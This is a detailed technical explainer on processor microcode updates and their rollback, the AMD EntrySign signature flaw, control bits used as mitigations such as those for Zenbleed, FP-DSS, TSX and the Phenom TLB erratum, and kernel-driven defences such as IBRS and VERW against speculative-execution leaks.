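Intel confirmed on 3 January 2018 that Meltdown and Spectre affected its processors. It already had microcode to help operating systems defend against Spectre v2, and *Intel Identifies Cause of Reboot Issue* (Nestor, 2018) identifies the release as the package dated 8 January. On 11 January Intel said that some customers' computers were restarting more often than usual after the update. At first it named only the older designs Haswell and Broadwell. On 17 January it added Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge, Skylake and Kaby Lake, which together covered most of the Core processors it had sold since 2011.

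Fortune's *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018) reports that on 22 January Intel asked customers, computer makers and cloud providers to stop installing the patch, and that Navin Shenoy, an Intel executive, apologised for the change in guidance. Intel had found the cause of the fault on Haswell and Broadwell processors, and two days earlier had begun sending its partners a corrected version to test.

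In the meantime, owners could go back to an older revision. Intel's *microcode revision guidance* (2018), dated 8 February, lists the revision to avoid and the one to use instead for each chip. Owners of Xeon E5 v3 server processors were to replace 0x3B with 0x3A. The older revision had no defence against Spectre v2, but the defences against Meltdown and Spectre v1 were unaffected. The table seems to have been prepared in haste, since it lists 0x23 as both the revision to avoid and the one to use for ordinary Haswell desktop and laptop chips.

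By then, further tests had cleared the update for most Skylake desktop and laptop chips, and Intel had released it again unchanged. Replacement updates for most Haswell and Broadwell chips were still at various stages of testing. HotHardware's *Intel's Latest Spectre Update Resolves Reboots On Haswell And Broadwell Systems* reports that a later version of the guidance marked almost all of those updates as ready for general use.

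Intel had properly signed all the faulty updates. A processor can use a signature to check who wrote an update, but not whether the update works. Intel had spent months developing these patches, yet the problem became widely known only after customers had installed them. Patching a processor therefore requires a way to reverse updates as well as load them.

How easily an owner could undo a microcode update depended on how it was delivered. If the operating system had loaded the update, the owner could remove it by restoring the old file and restarting, because the reset cleared the new microcode. If the update had come with new firmware, the owner needed older firmware or a corrected version from the computer's maker.

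### Why the processor may refuse to go back

An attacker who controls the operating system could also load an older update, which still has a valid signature but may lack the fix for a known flaw, and then exploit that flaw. Intel therefore gives each update a security version number in addition to its revision number. Once a processor has accepted an update, it rejects any other with a lower security version number.

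This rule would have blocked a return to the earlier update in January 2018 if the faulty one had carried a higher security version. Intel's 2023 design tries to satisfy both needs by letting the operator delay committing to the new security version. The processor runs the new update in the meantime, and the operator can still return to an earlier update if the machine proves unstable. Once the machine proves stable, the operator commits and can no longer go back.

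In Intel's example, a processor has committed to version 3, and the operator loads an update with version 7 that also sets a minimum of 5. The processor immediately commits to 5 and leaves 7 pending. The operator can then go back to an update with version 5 or 6, but the processor ignores one with version 4. It also ignores an update with version 8 until the operator has committed to 7. The minimum limits how much old, vulnerable microcode an attacker could bring back during the trial period.

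For each update, Intel will test and support rollback only to certain earlier versions. Software also shouldn't load microcode older than the version the firmware loaded, because that version may have applied settings that older microcode can't undo.

### EntrySign: a flaw in the check itself

All of these protections depend on the signature check, which did not work on AMD's Zen processors. Five Google researchers reported the flaw, later named EntrySign, to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix in December. On 21 January 2025 Tavis Ormandy, one of the five, pointed out on a public mailing list that the computer maker Asus had already mentioned the fix on a download page. AMD and Google announced the flaw on 3 February, and Google published the details on 5 March.

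*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that the flaw arose because AMD computed an update's fingerprint with a message authentication code instead of a proper hash. Unlike a proper hash, such a code depends on a secret key, and it protects a message only from people who don't know the key. Someone who knows the key can produce different contents with the same fingerprint, so AMD's genuine signature appears to cover the altered update.

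The key was also hard to keep secret, because every chip needs it to check updates and one compromised chip would reveal it for every chip that shares it. In fact, the researchers recognised the key in an old Zen 1 processor as an example from a public standards document, and AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected products on 7 April 2025, so the flaw covers five generations.

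An attacker needs administrator rights and kernel access to load malicious microcode, which disappears at the next restart. On a home computer, someone with that much access can already do almost anything. On cloud servers, however, AMD's SEV-SNP feature can encrypt a customer's virtual machine so that even the server's operator can't read it. EntrySign could let a dishonest operator, or an intruder with the operator's rights, break that protection. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks.

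AMD repaired the check with a microcode update that replaces the weak function with a secure hash. But the original check is in read-only memory and returns at every reset, so the repair has to load before any tampered update. AMD therefore also updated its Secure Processor, a separate processor on the chip, to make sure the repair loads before the main cores can try to install one.

Owners therefore need new firmware, and an operating-system package can't fully replace it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that newer AMD updates use a new signature format, which a computer with old firmware can't verify. Such a computer can't load any microcode newer than AMD's release of 27 October 2025. With an older Linux kernel, it may not even get that update and may fall back to the microcode in its firmware, so Linux developers changed the kernel to choose the last compatible version. Boards whose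 makers never issue the new firmware will also miss later microcode fixes, including those for flaws unrelated to EntrySign.

An update channel therefore needs defending too, because anyone who gets past its check gains the vendor's power over microcoded instructions. Few outside the vendor could notice a tampered update. Red Hat says in *CVE-2024-36347* that it has little or no insight into the microcode files it distributes and in most cases merely passes them on. Linux 6.14 added a second check, which accepts AMD updates only if their checksums are on a list in the kernel. This helps against a tampered file, but an attacker who controls the kernel can skip the list and write to the register directly. For confidential virtual machines, AMD lets customers check the repair without relying on the server's operator. They can request a signed report from the processor and confirm that the repair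 is in place before trusting the processor with any data.

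## Control bits that turn a feature off

Firmware and operating systems can also change a processor's behaviour without loading microcode, by writing a single bit to a control register. The chip's designers included that bit years earlier, before they knew of any flaw it could help with.

### Why designers build in switches

The features that make a processor fast are complicated and interact in ways that designers can't fully simulate before the first chips exist, so designers give many of them an off switch. If an early chip crashes, engineers can turn features off one by one until the crashes stop, to narrow down the cause. If the faulty feature isn't essential, the company can sell the chip with it off instead of spending months on a new stepping. The switch is jokingly called a "chicken bit" because an engineer who sets it has chickened out of using the feature.

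Firmware often sets these bits when the computer starts. AMD's (2008) guide to its Phenom and Opteron processors lists 30 errata. One of them can make a core execute the wrong instructions, and the firmware prevents this by setting bit 23 of register C001_1023. The kernel can also set such bits, and so can a microcode update, as the start-up routine in Intel's P6 updates did. Ordinary programs can't. A virtual machine's kernel generally can't either, because the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) blocks or ignores the attempt.

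AMD gave bit 23 no name and did not say what it does. Register C001_1029, which matters for two of the fixes below, is even more obscure. In the Stack Overflow question *amd de cfg 9 documentation*, Unlikus asked what bit 9 of this register does. Another user replied that AMD's manual for that processor family left the register out, and the best source they could offer was an academic paper that analysed bits 2 to 7. Vendors probably prefer to leave such bits undocumented, because a bit can mean different things in different generations of chip, and customers who relied on a documented switch would expect later chips to keep it.

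A control bit can turn off only features that the designers made switchable, and the processor needs another way to do the work. Branch prediction is easy to give up because the processor can wait at each branch instead. Some other faulty parts have no such fallback. On the chips in AMD's 2008 guide, two instructions that convert numbers to a less precise format could return a tiny number where the program's settings called for zero. AMD offered no workaround and planned no fix. The built-in temperature readings were also unreliable, and AMD could only advise computer makers to use an analogue sensor instead.

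### FP-DSS: one bit for a leaking divider

On 17 April 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed Floating Point Divider State Sampling (FP-DSS), a flaw in its first-generation Zen processors. The divider is the circuit that divides numbers with a fractional part. It can keep partial results from earlier divisions, which an attacker's thread can then leak, according to the Linux developers' description in the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards institute.

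The researchers found the flaw with an automated tool, described in *TREVEX* (2026), that tests finished chips without any knowledge of their circuits. It looks for data that moves unexpectedly between security contexts during speculative execution, for example from the kernel to an ordinary program. The researchers ran it on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and Zhaoxin, a Chinese manufacturer. They showed that an ordinary program, or even a malicious website, could use FP-DSS to leak data from the operating system.

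AMD nevertheless rated the severity as low, at 2.0 on a ten-point scale, arguing that the leaked data is limited in kind and that privileged code seldom uses floating-point arithmetic. The second argument is reasonable for the kernel but hardly applies to other victims. Programs in a neighbouring virtual machine may divide numbers frequently, and the developers of the hypervisor Xen warned that an attacker might infer data belonging to other guests.

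The remedy is to set bit 9 of register C001_1028. AMD left this to operating systems and listed no microcode update. The Xen.org security team published its code in *Xen Security Advisory 488 v1*. Each time Xen starts, the code works as follows:

1. It stops if Xen is itself running inside another hypervisor, because it could not change the register there.
2. It checks that the processor is a first-generation Zen. Some other AMD families don't have this register at all.
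3. It reads the register and stops if bit 9 is already set.
4. Otherwise it writes the old value back with bit 9 added.

Bits count from 0, so bit 9 has the value 2⁹ = 512, or 0x200 in hexadecimal. The last step is therefore

new value = old value OR 0x200.

The OR operation sets bit 9 and leaves every other setting in the register unchanged. The two hardware threads of a core share the register and may both write to it at once, which is harmless here because both calculate the same value.

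Linux developers described their version of the fix as "Fix that with a chicken bit" and added it to eight maintained kernel versions, from 5.10 to 7.0. AMD did not explain in its bulletin what the bit changes inside the divider or whether it slows division.

### Zenbleed: microcode first, the bit as a fallback

Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers who reported EntrySign, also discovered Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors that became public in July 2023. Like Downfall, it exposes old data in the vector registers. Ormandy points out in *Zenbleed* that even the standard library function that measures the length of a piece of text uses these registers, so passwords and other secrets regularly pass through them. Under certain conditions, the `vzeroupper` instruction, which clears the upper part of the registers, can corrupt them. An attacker can trigger this deliberately and read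 old data left by the other thread on the core or by the kernel.

AMD provided two remedies, new microcode and a control bit (bit 9 of register C001_1029). Setting the bit turns off move elimination for floating-point and vector registers. With move elimination, the processor can save time when a program copies one register to another by making both names refer to the same stored value.

Cooper's code in *x86/amd: Mitigations for Zenbleed* lets Xen choose between the microcode fix and the control bit. It contains a table of the first corrected microcode revision for each group of Zen 2 models. For models 0x30 to 0x3f, that revision is 0x0830107a. If such a chip is running 0x08301079, Xen sets the bit. If the operator then loads 0x0830107a while the machine is running, Xen checks again and clears the bit, which turns the processor's shortcut back on. Cooper preferred microcode because it slows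 the processor less. Petkov, in *x86/cpu/amd*, gave Linux the same preference.

The bit was useful because microcode was slow to arrive. One FreeBSD user noted that firmware for Ryzen chips was not due until November or December. In reply, *Re: Zenbleed* (2023) says "there is nothing to wait for" and gives a single command that adds 0x200 to the register on every core. The same writer thought it silly to build this into the FreeBSD kernel when microcode was the recommended solution. That seems too strict, since few owners would know to run such a command, and Xen and Linux set the bit for them. *AMD Zenbleed Vulnerability Fix Tested*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that some applications lost 15% of their speed with a fix in place, while games were unaffected.

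Linux developers later caused this bit to be set on the wrong chips. They moved the Zenbleed check into the code that prepares Zen 2 processors at start-up and removed the test for whether a chip was vulnerable, since only Zen 2 chips would now reach that code. However, Linux also ran the check on every AMD processor after loading microcode on a running machine, so a late load set bit 9 on chips of other generations. AMD's Allen (2024) restored a test for Zen 2 in *x86/CPU/AMD*, a correction merged on 11 October 2024. Cooper describes the bit's function as specific to Zen 2, so its effect on other chips is unknown. Software can check a microcode update's signature and whether the update fits the processor, but a register write has no such safeguard, and a processor accepts a bit meant for a different chip without reporting an error.

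### The Phenom erratum: a high price for stability

The bits for FP-DSS and Zenbleed each change a small part of the processor. In 2007 AMD had to turn off a more important part of its first quad-core chips, the desktop Phenom and the server Opteron known as Barcelona.

A processor needs address translations constantly, so it keeps recent ones in a small, fast table called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). If a translation isn't there, the processor fetches the page-table entry, usually from a cache. It also updates the entry to record that a program has used or changed the page. On these chips the update took several steps, and other cache activity could interrupt it. A core's second-level (L2) cache could move the old entry to the third-level (L3) cache, which all four cores shared, just before the updated entry went back into L2.

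The chip then held two different copies. According to AnandTech's *The "TLB Bug" Explained*, a second core could fetch the outdated copy and change it, leaving two cores with conflicting information about the same page. The computer could freeze or, worse, corrupt data without warning. AMD confirmed two ways to trigger the fault in practice: running a demanding benchmark on 64-bit Windows Vista, and running Windows XP under Xen.

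AMD numbered the fault erratum 298 and told firmware writers to set two bits, TlbCacheDis (bit 3 of register C001_0015) and an unnamed bit in register C001_1023. With these set, the processor no longer looked in its caches for page-table entries, so each time the TLB lacked a translation, the processor had to go to main memory, which is far slower. If any processor in a multiprocessor computer had the fault, AMD said to set the bits on all of them.

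AMD said publicly that the workaround could lower performance by as much as 10%, but a source told The Tech Report that the loss was 10% to 20%. Shimpi (2008), in *AMD's B3 Stepping Phenom Previewed, TLB Hardware Fix Tested*, measured it on a Phenom 9600:

| Test | Workaround off | Workaround on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYSmark 2007 (office work) | 117 | 105 | −10.3% |
| DivX (video encoding) | 74.3 frames per second | 72.0 frames per second | −3.1% |
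| Cinebench R10 (3D rendering) | 7,396 | 7,031 | −4.9% |
| 3ds Max 9 (3D graphics) | 7.20 | 6.47 | −10.1% |
| WinRAR (file compression) | 1,348 KB per second | 367 KB per second | −72.8% |

TechRadar's *Bug fix squishes AMD Phenom performance* summarises The Tech Report's own tests, which found an average performance loss of about 14%, but 29.9% in the image-analysis program picCOLOR and 57.1% in the web browser Firefox. AMD's figure was therefore a fair estimate for many programs but far too low for those that access scattered memory addresses. HotHardware conceded in *Phenom TLB workaround benchmarked* that every published Phenom review, including its own, had become somewhat misleading because the reviewers had tested without the workaround.

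AMD called the fault extremely rare and considered letting knowledgeable users choose speed over stability. It asked motherboard makers to enable the workaround by default and offer no option to disable it, so that users could turn it off only through OverDrive, AMD's tuning program for Windows. Motherboard makers could ignore this advice, and the Gigabyte board that Shimpi used had the option in its firmware. Meanwhile, AMD stopped shipping the affected Opterons to major server makers but kept selling Phenoms. This was defensible, because the owner of a games machine might sensibly accept a rare crash to avoid losing a tenth of its speed, but a company that runs a database can't accept silent corruption.

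The B3 stepping removed the fault in 2008. Its circuits move a page-table entry out of the L2 cache whenever they modify it, with very little loss of performance. A B3 chip ran Shimpi's WinRAR test at 1,357 KB per second. When he installed the chip, the workaround option no longer appeared in the firmware's menu.

### TSX: a feature that Intel turned off three times

Intel advertised Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX) as one of the main features of its Haswell processors. When several threads share data, each normally takes a lock before changing anything, and the others wait. With TSX, threads can skip the lock and work at the same time while the processor checks for conflicts. If it finds one, it aborts the transaction and discards the thread's changes, and the program falls back on the lock. Otherwise, it keeps all the changes.

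bit-tech's *Microcode updates to disable Intel TSX are on the way* (2021) cites Intel's claim that TSX could improve performance by up to 40%. In an advertisement for the SAP HANA database, Intel promised up to six times the performance on some in-memory workloads. These are best cases from a company selling processors, and they apply only to software that uses TSX. Still, the customers most likely to have paid for TSX also stood to lose the most performance when it was disabled.

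In 2014, a developer outside Intel found that TSX could make a system behave unpredictably. The fault affected every Haswell processor on the market and the first Broadwell chips, which were already in production (Cutress, 2014, *Intel Disables TSX Instructions*). According to The Register (2014), new motherboard firmware loaded a microcode patch that turned TSX off. Intel did not recall the chips. Motherboard makers could offer an option to turn TSX back on, but the blog post *Intel about to disable TSX instructions?* quotes Intel's statement that it would support the feature only for software development.

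Intel told server customers who needed TSX to wait for a later chip, Haswell-EX, which did contain a fix. As with the Phenom, the feature could return only with new silicon. Developers at CentOS, a Linux distribution, changed the standard C library so that programs avoided TSX on all Haswell processors except the Xeon E7 v3 (Haswell-EX) from stepping 4 onwards. They did this to protect computers that had not yet received the microcode.

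The second flaw, from 2019, was a security problem called TSX Asynchronous Abort (TAA). Linux kernel documentation's *TAA* explains that when another thread's activity aborts a transaction, instructions still running speculatively may read old data from the processor's internal buffers. The attacker then recovers this data through the cache. Only the attacker has to use TSX, so victims who don't use it are still exposed. Turning TSX off therefore protects everyone on the machine from TAA.

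On newer chips, a microcode update added a control register that could turn off TSX. Intel had shipped those chips without the register, so a chip can sometimes gain a switch after it leaves the factory. An update can presumably add a switch only where microcode already has some control over the feature, as it does over starting a transaction. Linux turns TSX off by default on chips with the new register. An administrator who needs TSX can keep it on and have the kernel clear the processor's buffers instead, but must also disable the second hardware thread on each core to stop attacks between threads.

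In *Zombieload TAA Benchmark Impact*, Larabel tested a dual Xeon Platinum 8280 server with TSX on and protected, on and vulnerable, and off. In Phoronix's *Zombieload V2 TAA Performance Impact Benchmarks On Cascade Lake*, the protection noticeably slowed the database RocksDB and the mathematics program GNU Octave. Redis, another database, tended to run faster with TSX, but the protection slowed it too.

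**2021.** The third shutdown followed a fault in the order in which transactions read and write memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Disables TSX for More CPUs via Microcode Updates*, Intel seems to have known of the fault since June 2018 and released a first fix that October. Intel's *Performance Monitoring Impact of TSX Memory Ordering Issue* shows that this fix disabled one of the two ways of using TSX and could put unexpected values in one of the counters programmers use to measure performance. In June 2021 Intel turned off the rest of TSX by default on most 6th- to 9th-generation Core processors, and later did the same on some 10th-generation chips.

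Intel designed the change to keep existing programs working. The processor still reports that it supports TSX and still accepts the instruction that starts a transaction, but it aborts every transaction immediately. A correctly written program then uses its lock, as it would after any conflict, and produces the right answer more slowly. Updated software can check a new status bit and skip the attempt, and the operating system can use another control bit to hide TSX completely. Red Hat's *Intel June 2021 Microcode Update* adds that developers can stop the forced aborts, but that this mode is unsupported and may cause memory-ordering errors.

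Some home users also wanted the feature back. In *No TSX on i9-10980HK* (2021), a discussion among users of RPCS3, a program that runs PlayStation 3 games on a PC, a laptop owner called Panovich restored TSX by putting an older microcode revision back into his firmware, and reported 50 frames per second in one game. Ani had advised against undoing security patches this way and warned that some manufacturers' computers might not allow it. Panovich's laptop may have been at little risk if he used it mainly for games, but he had also removed every other correction in the newer microcode.

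### LFENCE: a bit that makes a software fix possible

Bit 1 of register C001_1029, which also holds the Zenbleed bit, turns on a stricter form of LFENCE, an x86 instruction that makes the processor complete earlier memory reads before later ones. On many AMD processors, later instructions of other kinds may still start early. Setting bit 1 makes LFENCE hold back all later instructions until the earlier ones have finished.

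This is useful against Spectre v1. If a programmer or compiler puts an LFENCE between the bounds check and the read, the read has to wait for the check. Without the bit, the same LFENCE might not stop the attack. But the bit doesn't protect programs that lack an LFENCE in the right place, which run exactly as before.

Cooper's *x86/amd: Fix race editing DE_CFG* explains which chips need software to set the bit that makes LFENCE strict. LFENCE is always strict on Zen 3 and later processors, and on two old AMD families that lack the register. On the chips in between, system software has to set the bit. A kernel inside a virtual machine usually can't, and older versions of the hypervisors Xen and bhyve rejected the write, which crashed the operating system OpenBSD. Xen now accepts the write and silently ignores it. When Xen runs as a guest and can't confirm that the bit is set, it treats LFENCE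 as not strict.

Xen had two functions that wrote to the same register, one to set the LFENCE bit and the other to set the Zenbleed bit. Each was safe alone, but the two threads of a core could run different functions at the same moment. One thread might read the register, the other might then set the Zenbleed bit, and the first would write back the old value, clearing that bit. In November 2025 Cooper proposed a single function that computes both bits and writes them together. His first draft contained a reversed condition, so it would have skipped every processor that has the register and continued only on the two families that don't. Jan Beulich, another Xen developer, spotted the error in review the same day.

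## Microcode that gives the operating system new commands

An LFENCE protects only the code that contains it. Several of the largest security fixes since 2018 also work only if software uses them. A microcode update adds a command to the processor, but the leak remains until a kernel or hypervisor issues that command at the right moment.

Vendors split the work between microcode and the operating system because microcode has too little information to do all of it. The processor detects a change of privilege when a program calls the kernel, and a change of page tables when the kernel switches to another program, but it has no record of who owns each program or whether two programs trust each other. The kernel has those records because it started the programs. Microcode could clear the processor's internal state at every switch, but a busy server may enter the kernel hundreds of thousands of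 times a second, and most of those entries pose no danger.

### Three controls against Spectre v2

In January 2018, Intel released microcode that added three controls against Spectre v2, an attack that mistrains the predictor for a victim's indirect branches. Intel soon had to withdraw that microcode. AMD supports the same three controls on many of its processors.

| Control | Where software sets it | What it stops | When software uses it |
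|---|---|---|---|
| IBRS (indirect branch restricted speculation) | Bit 0 of register 0x48 | Less privileged code steering the kernel's or hypervisor's indirect branches | On each entry to the kernel or hypervisor |
| STIBP (single thread indirect branch predictors) | Bit 1 of register 0x48 | One hardware thread steering the other thread on its core | While a program that needs protection runs |
| IBPB (indirect branch predictor barrier) | Bit 0 of register 0x49 | Earlier code steering the branches of later code | Between programs or virtual machines that don't trust each other |

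IBRS and STIBP are settings that stay on until software turns them off. IBPB is a single command, which takes effect once.

On the chips of 2018, a kernel that relies on IBRS writes a 1 to bit 0 as soon as a program calls it, and usually writes a 0 just before it returns, so that the program runs at full speed. The kernel can't save time by leaving the bit at 1, because on some of these chips, predictions learned before the switch to the kernel can still affect it unless it writes the bit again afterward.

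The kernel uses IBPB to protect one program from another when it switches between them, because IBRS does not separate programs with the same privilege. IBPB does not protect two programs from each other while they run at the same time on the two threads of a core, so STIBP covers that case.

All three can slow the processor considerably. An IBPB could take thousands of clock cycles on the chips of that period, and the predictor then has to relearn the next program's branches. Linux therefore issues it by default only when switching to or from programs that request protection.

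In November 2018, Linux developers were preparing a version that turned STIBP on for every program. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, objected that some workloads had lost 50% of their speed, and that people who worried about such attacks already turned the second thread off. The developers then limited STIBP mainly to programs that request it. They could not have set this limit in microcode, because the limit depends on what each program is for.

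Linux mostly avoided IBRS for its kernel in 2018 because it was slow, and instead used retpoline, the compiler's replacement for indirect branches. Linux returned to IBRS on Skylake-era Intel chips in July 2022, after Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich published Retbleed, an attack on the return instructions that retpoline uses. They measured a 39% overhead with the Intel fix.

### Enhanced IBRS

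Intel built a version with less overhead, enhanced IBRS, into later chips, starting with its Cascade Lake servers in 2019. The kernel sets the same bit once, at start-up, and the hardware then keeps less privileged code from influencing the kernel's branch predictions. The kernel doesn't have to write the bit again at every entry. Software can check for the feature by reading bit 1 of register 0x10A. AMD added a similar feature, Automatic IBRS, in Zen 4.

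Torvalds had attacked this plan in January 2018. He thought a processor should be safe without the operating system having to turn the protection on, and suspected that Intel had made it optional because it would be too slow to leave on. His first point still seems right, since a kernel that doesn't support the bit gets no benefit from it. His suspicion about speed turned out to be too pessimistic, and Linux now turns enhanced IBRS on by default.

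Spectre v2 attacks remained possible after Enhanced IBRS. In 2022 VUSec, a research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that a program could still influence which of the kernel's own earlier destinations the processor predicted. The same group has since disclosed Branch Target Reuse. According to Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, this attack targets just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs and are used in browsers, language runtimes and the kernel.

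Another gap, VMScape, was disclosed in 2025. It let a virtual machine steer branches in the ordinary program that manages it on the host. To prevent this, Linux issues an IBPB after a virtual machine has run and before that program resumes. 快科技's *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that VMScape affects every AMD generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and several from Intel, but not the coming Zen 6, whose circuits isolate the predictor's entries by context. Linux developers are still adding the code that recognises this hardware fix, and a kernel without it would presumably keep issuing barriers that Zen 6 doesn't need.

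### A second function for an old instruction

VERW dates from Intel's 80286 processor of 1982. It checks whether a program may write to a segment, an old way of dividing up memory, and records the answer in a flag. Modern operating systems make little use of segments, so the instruction was almost unused by May 2019, when Intel disclosed a group of flaws called microarchitectural data sampling (MDS). These flaws let a program read leftover data from small buffers between the core and its caches.

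Intel's microcode gave the VERW instruction a second function. VERW still checks the segment, but when it reads its operand from memory it also overwrites the leaky buffers. The kernel runs it just before returning to a program, so no old data is left in the buffers for the program to find. On the Intel chips of the time, this added several hundred cycles to each return.

Reusing an old instruction has an advantage over adding a register. The processor raises an error if a kernel writes to a register that the chip doesn't have, but VERW runs without an error on a chip with old microcode and clears nothing. So for MDS, Linux runs VERW even if it finds no sign of the new microcode, in case it is inside a virtual machine whose host has the update but doesn't report it.

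VERW clears the buffers only at a switch between security domains. On chips vulnerable to MDS, an attacker on one thread could read the buffers while the victim was still running on the core's other thread. Complete protection therefore also required turning off the second thread. Apple measured performance losses of up to 40% in some tests of its Macs with both measures in place.

### Transient Scheduler Attacks

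AMD's processors did not have the MDS flaws, but in July 2025 AMD adopted the same remedy for a different flaw. According to The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich found the flaw while stress-testing the barriers between programs, kernels and virtual machines. *USN-7833-4* (2025), an Ubuntu notice reposted by Devicebase, credits six of them, including Oleksii Oleksenko and Flavien Solt.

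The flaw begins with what AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) calls a false completion. When an instruction loads a value from memory, the processor often predicts that the value is in the first-level (L1) cache and schedules the instructions that depend on it before it arrives. Sometimes the load then fails to complete, but the dependent instructions have already started with whatever data was there, which may belong to someone else. The processor detects the failure, repeats the load and reruns the dependent instructions with the right value.

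Meltdown's method of recovering the stolen value doesn't work here. Loads and stores that receive the invalid data don't fetch anything or change the cache, so no page of an attacker's array becomes faster to read. But the invalid data can change how long other instructions take, and an attacker may be able to measure that.

AMD described two variants, which differ in where the stale data comes from.

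**TSA-L1** leaks data from the L1 cache. The data at each address can be stored in any of several slots, called ways. To save time, the processor guesses the right way by comparing microtags, which are short hashes of addresses. Two addresses can have the same microtag. Suppose the kernel has just read a password into one way, and the attacker then loads from one of its own addresses with a matching microtag. The processor picks the way that holds the password and passes the data on before the full address check fails. AMD found that this could leak data from the kernel to a program, from a hypervisor to a virtual machine, and between programs or virtual machines.

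**TSA-SQ** leaks data from the store queue, which holds values waiting to be written to memory. A load can match a store whose data isn't ready yet and receive the data an older store left in the same entry. The queue is small, and the code that runs during a switch between virtual machines usually fills it with other values. AMD therefore thought the only likely leaks were from the kernel to a program.

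In both cases the attacker has only a brief opportunity, because the processor corrects the microtag or the queue entry as soon as it detects the mistake. The attacker generally has to make the victim repeat the same work many times. This is easiest against the kernel, which any program can call repeatedly. AMD did not believe that a malicious website could carry out the attack.

### When to run VERW

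AMD's microcode update makes VERW clear the structures behind both variants, but only when the most privileged software runs it, so an ordinary program can't use it to protect itself. AMD also warned that the usual commands for emptying caches may not stop TSA-L1, so the kernel can't rely on them instead.

A program's call to the kernel then goes as follows:

1. The program asks the kernel to do something, such as reading a file.
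2. The kernel does the work and leaves traces of its data in the L1 cache and the store queue.
3. Just before returning, the kernel runs VERW.
4. The program resumes, and a false completion can no longer pick up the kernel's data.

The order matters because any secret the kernel touches after step 3 is exposed again. Step 3 also protects against leaks between two programs, because the processor must go through the kernel to switch between them. A hypervisor takes an equivalent step before it hands the processor to a virtual machine.

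AMD also told kernel developers to run VERW before putting a thread to sleep. The two threads of a core normally can't read each other's entries in the store queue, but when one goes idle, its older stores may become visible to the other. If the kernel uses MWAIT, which puts a thread to sleep until a chosen memory location changes, it has to run VERW before the companion instruction that selects the location. Otherwise, the processor may not reach its low-power states.

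AMD said these measures may slow a system and left administrators to decide whether they need them, as Intel had done with its fix for Downfall.

### How software detects the new microcode

A kernel has to know whether VERW has its second function before it can report that a machine is protected. Intel's MDS microcode added a bit for this to the output of `cpuid`, the instruction that reports a chip's features. AMD also defined such a bit, VERW_CLEAR, but affected chips don't set it even after loading the update, so a kernel running directly on the hardware must compare the microcode revision with a list. For one stepping of the EPYC 9004 server chip, the first corrected revision is 0x0A10114C, and a kernel that finds an earlier revision must treat VERW as useless against TSA.

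This method isn't reliable inside a virtual machine, because the hypervisor controls what the guest can read about the processor. AMD therefore asked hypervisor developers to have their software check the microcode revision and set VERW_CLEAR in the `cpuid` output it gives guests. The physical chip never reports this bit, so a guest's protection depends on the hypervisor setting it.

Two more bits, TSA_L1_NO and TSA_SQ_NO, each mark a chip as immune to one of the variants. Processors older than Zen 3 are immune but don't set the bits, so AMD told kernel developers to infer immunity from the processor family and hypervisor developers to set the bits for guests. Zen 5 chips don't set the bits either, and the guidance said these chips were not vulnerable. Any kernel that followed the guidance would have skipped VERW on Zen 5, whatever microcode the chip was running.

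Linux shows the result of such checks in a status line for each flaw. For MMIO stale data, a related Intel flaw whose mitigation also relies on VERW, one possible line is "Vulnerable: Clear CPU buffers attempted, no microcode". In *Missing processor MMIO stale data mitigation on GCP VMs*, a Google Cloud forum discussion, a customer whose security scan had flagged this flaw asked for formal proof that the host was protected. The accepted answer pointed to that status line and to Google's general security papers. Neither would establish whether the host was protected, because a guest shows the same line whether the host lacks the microcode or has it but doesn't report it.

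### AMD's reversal on Zen 5

In November 2026 AMD withdrew its statement about Zen 5. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) quotes AMD as now saying that these chips are "impacted differently from previously characterized AMD processors". Both previously known variants affect them, and so does a third, CVE-2026-0004, which can expose data in the L1 cache. Developers of the Xen hypervisor call this third variant TSA-Fill. AMD says the attack is complex and requires running code on the machine. Neither AMD nor Google reported any real attacks.

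The parts of the fix arrived separately. Linux's collection of firmware files had contained the Zen 5 microcode since 23 September, about seven weeks before the news. A server that installed it in September gained a more powerful VERW, but a kernel that still treated Zen 5 as immune would not normally run it. Linux developers then added code to treat Zen 5 as vulnerable, and the Xen project published patches for its hypervisor. By 12 November Debian had corrected the kernel for the new variant only in its unstable branch, so its released versions remained vulnerable.

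Distributors had also been slow to release fixes for the original flaws. Ubuntu's notice for one of its Google Cloud kernels is dated 31 October 2025, almost four months after the disclosure.

The longest chain of dependencies was on Google Cloud, which rents out virtual machines on Turin, the Zen 5 generation of AMD's EPYC server chips. Google had already protected these virtual machines from each other and from leaks out of the host. It could not complete the protection itself, because a program's call to the kernel of its own virtual machine normally bypasses the hypervisor. Only the guest's kernel can run VERW at that point.

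Customers therefore had to install a new kernel from their operating system's publisher. Google, meanwhile, began updating the processor information that its virtual machines report, so that a patched kernel would turn its protection on. Once that update had reached a machine, the customer had to stop it completely and start it again. Google warned that "Rebooting the guest OS isn't enough". A reboot restarts the software inside the virtual machine but presumably keeps the virtual processor that the host created for it and its old information. Google did not say how customers could tell when the update had arrived, and gave no interim advice to those whose publisher had not yet released the new kernel.

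Other repairs on the same service require no action from customers. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported that engineers had fixed a hypervisor flaw by patching the host machines while they were running, and that no one needed to restart anything. The flaw was entirely in software that Google controls.

Each missing part leaves a different hole:

| Missing part | What happens |
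|---|---|
| Microcode | VERW still runs, but doesn't clear the data behind the leak |
| Kernel update on a physical machine | The processor can clear the data, but the kernel never runs VERW for this purpose |
| Hypervisor update | Data can leak from the host to a virtual machine or between virtual machines, and guests may get wrong information about the chip |
| Kernel update in a virtual machine | Programs inside that machine can still spy on each other and on its kernel |
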